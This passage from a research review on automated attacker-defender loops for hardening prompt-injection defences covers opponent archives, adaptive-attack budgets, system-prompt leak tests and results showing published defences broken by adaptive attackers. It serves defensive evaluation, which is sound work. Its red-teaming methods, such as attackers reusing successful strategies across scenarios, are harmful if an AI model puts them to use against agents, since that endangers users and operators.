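The 77% drop in three-way cycles mentioned earlier is the total across all these runs when K is ten instead of one. Each result is an average over 20 battles with random starting positions, and the program with the higher score wins. A program gets points for staying alive, and gets more when fewer opponents survive. The paper gives the percentage but not the number of cycles, so it is hard to tell how common cycles were to begin with.

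A longer history made cycles rarer, and keeping varied candidates within each round also protected the search. The search sorted candidate programs by how many threads they ran and how much memory they used, and kept the best of each kind. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best program overall, the search produced weaker programs, especially in later rounds. Playing old opponents shows which programs are good, while keeping varied candidates gives the search more places to find one.

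Core War is only an analogy for a prompt loop. Its programs run in a self-contained simulator with fixed scoring rules, whereas an attack prompt works through a language model whose replies vary, and a judge may score the result wrongly. Core War programs also have no honest users to serve, so the game has no equivalent of a defence that wins by refusing everything.

The opponents in Core War share memory and attack each other as well as the new program. The new program can therefore do well partly because its opponents destroy one another, whereas stored attackers are usually run against a defence prompt one at a time.

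The game may also suit this method unusually well. Programs from separate runs produced increasingly similar results, which suggests that a good general strategy exists, like D4 in the worked example, and that the search tends to find it.

### Historical opponents in CoER

CoER trains only the newest attacker and defender, but sometimes matches each against older versions of the other. Of the training contests that involve an injection, 40% match the newest attacker with the newest defender, 25% use an old attacker against the newest defender, 25% use the newest attacker against an old defender, and 10% use fixed attack templates.

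In CoER, each stored version is a separate nine-billion-parameter model, so keeping it ready to play takes expensive hardware. CoER has room for four old versions on each side, and they use 16 of the 40 GPUs that run the contests. A prompt loop can switch opponents by loading a different text, so its main constraint is the number of matches.

The loop saves a version every 10 updates and considers changing the pool every 20. A new version stays in a probation slot until it has 32 results in each of seven task areas, or 224 in total. This makes it less likely to earn a permanent place through early luck. For an attacker with a true success rate of 35%, the margin of error after 224 results is still about 6 percentage points.

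Each version's fitness is its average recent reward across the seven areas. The chance of filling a free slot is proportional to

own fitness − lowest fitness in the pool + 0.01

With fitness scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, three versions would have chances of 50%, 33% and 17% of taking the first slot. If a fourth version with a score of 0.20 joined them, the chances would be 34%, 33%, 32% and 1%. A difference of 0.01, well within the margin of error, can change the chances a lot or hardly at all, depending on the weakest version present. The versions are also scored against different opponents, since each is judged on the contests it happened to play.

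Zhang and colleagues trained versions in which neither side, one side or both sides trained against old opponents. The next table gives results from before a later fine-tuning stage. The first two columns of results are for the defender, and the last shows how each version's attacker performed against an untrained agent.

| Who faced old opponents | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success on an untrained agent |
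|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 28.48% | 51.73% | 57.40% |
| Defender only | 27.97% | 52.15% | 58.20% |
| Attacker only | 27.55% | 52.65% | 63.10% |
| Both sides | 26.37% | 54.09% | 65.65% |

Training both sides against old opponents lowered the attack success rate by 2.1 points, or 25 of 1,187 cases. That is within the margin of error of about 3.6 points, and each result comes from one training run. Giving old attackers to the defender alone, the direct remedy for forgetting, changed the rate by only half a point. The larger effect was on the attacker, which became noticeably stronger after training against old defenders. Zhang and colleagues did not replay old attackers against each of these defenders, so the comparison measures general resistance to attack rather than forgetting.

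CoER reduced attack success from 41.3% to 0.2%, but the loop itself only reduced it to 25.8%. The rest of the reduction came from fine-tuning on 5,760 examples in which stronger models completed their tasks safely. Stored attackers also helped by attacking those stronger models while the models produced the examples. Zhang and colleagues compared these examples with ones made under fixed attacks, keeping the stronger models, number of examples and number of updates the same.

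| Defender before fine-tuning | Success rate after examples with fixed attacks | After examples with stored attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.00% | 5.98% |
| Trained in the loop | 9.01% | 0.25% |

This is the clearest evidence that storing an attacker can be more useful than storing an attack, but it does not show that adding old attackers improves on using the newest one alone. The test attacker came from the same loop as the stored ones, which favours the last column. On another benchmark, attacks written by GPT-5.4 succeeded 14.1% of the time against the fine-tuned defender, compared with 15.8% before fine-tuning. Much of the improvement may be specific to attackers from the loop.

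### The remedies compared

The table lists the remedies from this and earlier sections. An ablation compares a system with the same system minus one part.

| Remedy | What the loop stores | Failure it addresses | Does an ablation isolate it? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax mix of old opponents, Man and colleagues | Every skill library on both sides | Cycling and forgetting | Partly. Archive and weighting together cut attack success from 36.2% to 31.1%, in one run each | Prompts |
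| Longer opponent history, Kumar and colleagues | Past winning programs | Cycling | Yes. 77% fewer cycles, partly by design | Program code, written by an LLM with fixed weights |
| One version per type, Dharna and colleagues | The better of two similar programs | Narrowing | Partly. The newest-only method differs in other ways too, and also beat human designs in one game | Program code, written by an LLM with fixed weights |
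| Old opponents for both sides, Zhang and colleagues | Up to four playable models a side | Forgetting and narrowing | Yes, in one run each. Attack success fell from 28.5% to 26.4%, within the margin of error | Weights |
| Replay pool in DACE | Old attack texts | Forgetting | Yes, in single runs. Success on an outside test was 6.8% with the pool and 16.0% without | Weights |
| Coverage reward in DACE | Number of attacks of each type | Narrowing | Yes, in single runs. Success on the same test was 6.8% with the reward and 15.0% without | Weights |
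| Feedback buffer in AEGIS | Earlier criticism of a prompt | Possibly forgetting | Partly. Final results were 15 to 20% worse without it, but the test did not measure forgetting | Prompts |
| Populations with peer-relative credit, Pahwa and colleagues | Four current models a side | Narrowing and loss of learning signal | Partly. Matched credit added 2.3 points of accuracy on unfamiliar code | Weights |
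| Reduced virulence, Cartlidge and Bullock | Nothing | Loss of learning signal | Yes, in simple evolutionary problems | Neither |

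## Judging the defence that comes out

When the loop ends, the operator has a set of saved defence prompts and a record of scores from the loop's own matches. Those scores can make the defence look better or worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues' tests against fixed opponents showed that the defence improved during the CoER training run, even though the attack success rate in training rose from 29.3% in the first quarter to 39.9% in the last and the defender's average reward fell from 0.302 to 0.186. They read these changes as a sign of growing pressure from the attacker.

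### Choosing the version to deploy

Before the loop starts, the operator should set aside some tasks for choosing among the saved versions and others for the final test. A random split is not enough, because it can put two rewordings of one attack on different sides. Keeping whole kinds of attack out of the loop gives a better idea of how the defence handles something new.

Choosing a defence and running the final test on it need separate tasks, because the best of many noisy scores usually makes a defence look better than it is. Suppose 20 saved defences each let through 20% of attacks, and the operator tests each on 100 different tasks. The lowest measured rate among them will be about 12% or 13% on average.

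A sensible rule is to set a minimum benign utility in advance and, among the versions that meet it, pick the one with the best worst-case performance. The starting prompt should be among the candidates, since a loop that cycles may have produced nothing better.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

The operator should then test the chosen defence against an attacker that was not used to produce it. This attacker should use a different model or search method from the loop's attacker, have access to the defence prompt, and be able to change its attack after each failure. If the operator revises the defence in response to the results, this attacker has become part of the loop, and the next test needs a new one.

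*Adaptive Adversaries* shows how much the number of attempts matters. Three models played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, for 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could learn from each reply, while the defender saw every attempt as a new conversation. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker won within a given number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
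|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. The rates were still rising at 15 attempts, so the last row does not show their maximum. The two strongest defenders also swap places between 10 and 15 attempts, but the gaps between them are too small to mean much.

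The measured risk also depends on the attacker. Against the same three defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%, so an operator who tested only with GPT-5.4 would have reported about a third of the risk found with Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring rule can also change the results. If protected text anywhere in the output counts as a success, the 945 contests contain 152 successes instead of 108. Some of the extra cases are refusals that repeat the attacker's words, so the broader count isn't necessarily better. The conference abstract of *Adaptive Adversaries* gives slightly different rates for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

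### Short tests and long ones

Deep and colleagues first ran their evolving attacker for 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, against each of nine configurations. The undefended chatbot leaked its whole system prompt. The prompt with security rules at both ends looked almost secure, because only one of the 250 attacks leaked anything, and that leak scored 0.05 out of 1. In the longer run described earlier, the same defence failed at round 277, with a leak that scored 0.95. The team concludes that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk greatly overestimating a defence, but this defence would also have passed a test of 200 rounds.

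According to the paper's summary, every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. This is true of the defences tested one at a time, but the team also tested them all together, without the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks on this combination, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. An attack that finds a single secret scores 0.30, so none extracted a secret verbatim. Combining defences therefore helped more than the summary suggests, at least for 500 rounds.

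The exact round at which each defence failed is less certain, because the paper describes repeat runs only for the two configurations with the output filter. An evolving attacker could easily succeed much earlier or later on a second run.

### Published defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence against relying on fixed tests. It examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers with large budgets that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

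The next table shows part of their results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Spotlighting is a prompt technique that marks which text the model should trust, and PIGuard is a separate classifier for detecting injections.

| Model and defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
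|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never works on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence would get a perfect score on that test. Reports should therefore always include results for the undefended model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard also gets a perfect score against the fixed attack, but the adaptive search still succeeds 71% of the time, and the agent completes only about half as many legitimate tasks.

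Nasr and colleagues write that prompt defences made the models no more robust. The GPT-5 Mini results don't quite fit that claim, because Spotlighting lowered the adaptive success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce in 80 scenarios. But the search varied a lot between runs, and the team expects that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

Two of the 12 defences closely resemble what a loop produces. RPO is a defence prompt that an optimiser tuned against a collection of generated attacks, and new attackers got past it 96% and 98% of the time. Data Sentinel is a detector whose developers trained its weights with a minimax objective to withstand adaptive attackers, but it also failed to stop the new attacker. Optimising a defence against one attacker therefore does not guarantee that it will resist a different one.

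Research on image classifiers also gives some support for optimising attacks and defences in a loop. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed repeatedly, and the methods that did help kept searching for new attacks during training. But they protected only against the kinds of attack that the search could produce.

The team compared its automated search with human attackers on 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them. The more than 500 entrants in a competition together broke all 29, and the best participant among those who tried every scenario broke 75%. An operator protecting something valuable should therefore include human attackers in the final test.

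### The most robust model in November 2026

Newer models resist attacks much better, but they still fail against a strong enough attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested seven models against 16 cooperating attack agents. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attackers had 150 queries per scenario and 66% when they had the full 320. The next best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, resisted 34% and 10%.

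There were 100 scenarios, so the attackers broke 13 in the first 150 queries and another 21 in the remaining 170. Their progress had not slowed when the budget ran out, so a larger budget would probably have lowered the 66% further.

Letting the attackers reuse strategies that worked may matter even more. For the main results, the team gave them a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In a separate test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 150 queries, the same attackers started with an empty list. The model resisted 35% of attacks when the list stayed empty, but only 5% when the attackers could add each successful strategy and use it in later scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues don't report this test for Gemini 4 Argon as the defender, so its resistance to an attacker that learns between scenarios could be well below 66%.

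These figures measure the model alone, because the team switched off the protections that Google runs outside it. The attacker's goal was always a harmless but unrelated tool call, so a model could not resist the attack just by recognising danger. With 100 scenarios, the 66% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Even so, a defence prompt in a loop usually works with a weaker model than this one, so near-perfect resistance in the loop's own scores should make an operator first suspect that the attacker is weak.

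### Replaying the archive and testing honest work

After the outside test, the operator should check for forgetting by replaying the stored attacks, with new attempts against both the old and new defences, as described earlier. Attacks that once succeeded can fail on replay even when the defender has not changed. *Adaptive Adversaries* reran 62 attack sequences that had each succeeded once, and they worked 67% of the time on the same model and 12% of the time on the other two models.

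Transfer between models was also uneven. Sequences that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. If the archived attacks come from a loop that used a weaker model and they all fail on the deployed model, that may be only weak evidence that the defence prompt works.

Benign utility needs to be measured as carefully as attack success. One experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* added a paragraph to the defence prompt that told the model to trust the main task over later text contradicting it. Attack success over six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%, but did not change in a scenario about protecting another user's password. On ordinary requests, the model gave 22 helpful answers out of 30 before the change and 23 after. With so few requests, the margin of error is about 22 points,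 so a serious loss of usefulness could have gone unnoticed.

Allowing retries can hide needless refusals. In a competition based on the same benchmark, one team's defence gave a helpful answer to 71% of ordinary requests on the first attempt. Its score rose to 90% when the organisers allowed up to three attempts, each with a new question. The first-attempt figure is more relevant because a real user who gets a refusal may not try again.

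### Repeating the whole optimisation

One good defence prompt may come from a lucky run. To judge the procedure that produced it, the operator has to repeat the whole loop with different starting prompts and random choices. Retesting the same final prompt many times measures only how good that prompt is.

A few repeats may not be enough to compare two procedures. Suppose the final attack success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs of each procedure, their averages have to differ by about 7 points before the difference is clearly more than chance would easily explain. With ten runs of each, about 3 points is enough. Most of the gains from archives in earlier sections were between 2 and 9 points, measured with one run each.

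Repeating the attack on a finished defence is also useful. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), the defender is a detector of state-run propaganda accounts, and both sides learn by changing weights. The researchers froze each finished detector and trained new attackers against it, with the same budget for every detector and five new random seeds. In the worst case over the attackers' starting points, the detector missed 81% of accounts after training on fixed data, 64% after a contest with one kind of attacker, and 23% after training on attackers from ten separate contests.

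The new attackers had equal budgets, so this is a fair test of the three detectors. But the improvement may not all come from variety, because running ten contests before training the final detector probably takes far more computation than running one.

### Crediting the loop or the archive

If the final defence is good, the operator may still want to know which parts of the procedure were worth the model calls they used. Finding out takes three comparisons, each with the same number of model calls as the full loop.

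1. Improve only the defender, against the starting attacker. If this does as well as the full loop, the attacker did not need to evolve.
2. Run latest-only training. If this does as well, the full loop gained nothing from its archive or from its rules for using it.
3. Run the full loop without the archive, and replace each old opponent with another one from the current round. The number of opponents then stays the same, so any difference comes from keeping old ones.

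A made-up example shows why the two training methods must be compared at the same number of calls. Suppose the current defence prompt lets through 40% of attacks, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of finding a rule that cuts this to 20%. The loop tests every rewrite on 20 attacks and always recognises the better prompt. Latest-only training tries one rewrite a round for ten rounds. A loop with five stored attackers tries one rewrite for each, or five a round. Suppose also that all five attackers use the same attack, so that the archive itself gives no advantage.

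| Procedure | Rewrites | Test attacks | Chance of finding the better rule | Average final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-only training | 10 | 200 | 40% | 32% |
| Archive of five attackers | 50 | 1,000 | 92% | 22% |
| Latest-only training, equal budget | 50 | 1,000 | 92% | 22% |

The last row shows that the extra rewrites and tests, not the archive, account for the entire 10-point reduction in attack success rate between the first two rows.

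Testing each candidate against more attacks improves selection even when the number of rewrites stays the same. If two candidates have true success rates of 20% and 30%, testing each against 20 attacks identifies the better one about 77% of the time, and testing each against 100 attacks does so about 95% of the time. An archive that provides five times as many test attacks therefore improves selection, whatever the stored attacks contain.

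The count should include calls to the attacker, the defender, the target and the judge, and any matches played only to fill a cross-play table. With a fixed total, using an archive leaves fewer calls for new rewrites, so it may give worse results than having no archive at a small budget but better results at a large one. The comparison is therefore worth making at two or more budgets. For a replay pool like the one in DACE, the equivalent control would fill the 32 replay places with new attacks instead of leaving them empty.

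Pahwa and colleagues measure their budget by the number of attempts run through the program that checks exploits. Their population method did about as well as a control that took several attempts from a single model, but it needed only half as much checking. Comparing final scores alone would not have shown this saving.

Equal numbers of training steps do not always mean equal training budgets. *Learning to Attack and Defend* removes one component at a time and trains every version for 300 steps with each of three random seeds. The full method was the safest on average and varied least between seeds, and compliance with harmless requests hardly changed. This is a good design, but the full method's attacker had already been trained on single messages, and the 300 steps do not seem to include that training.

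Comparisons between defences should also account for the computation each one uses while handling a request. EvoDefense can revise its defence several times per request. Li and colleagues report that, on a small Qwen model, one common automated attack succeeded 8.1% of the time with one round of defence and 2.8% with two, with little consistent gain beyond two to five rounds. If the two-round version is compared with a rival that gets only one try, its advantage may come from the second try rather than from the method.

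The same reasoning applies to claims about the attacker. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) studies attacks on LLM agents that answer questions by searching the web. Both sides change in the main experiment, so a separate control keeps the defence fixed for three rounds while the attacks evolve. In a small cross-play comparison, the round 3 attacker also lowered the agent's accuracy more than the round 1 attacker did, against the defenders from all three rounds. Together, these tests make it unlikely that the attacker only seemed to improve because the defence got worse.

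### What a report on a loop should contain

A reader can judge a loop's result from the following information.

| Question | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Do the scores mean what they seem to? | The exact models and settings, the rule for counting a success, the number of attempts behind each rate, and the results of a human check on the judge |
| Did the two sides cycle? | A cross-play table that includes the starting versions, with the number of attempts per cell, and the text of every saved prompt |
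| Did the defender forget? | For each old attack, its success rate now and against the best earlier defence, both from new attempts, and the same for old harmless requests |
| Did the loop lose its learning signal? | For each round, the share of tasks on which every attempt ended the same way, and how often the target refused without help from the defence |
| Did the attacker narrow? | The kinds of attack in each round and a measure of variety in meaning, adjusted for length |
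| How did the operator choose the final version? | The selection rule, the number of versions compared, and confirmation that the final test used other tasks |
| How strong is the defence? | Success rates for an outside adaptive attacker at several query budgets, next to the undefended model and the starting prompt |
| What does the defence cost honest users? | Benign utility with and without an attacker, and false alarms on first attempts, using requests that resemble attacks |
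| Would the procedure work again? | The result of every complete run, including failed ones, and what differed between them |
| Did the loop or the archive cause the gain? | The three comparisons above, with the total model calls for each |
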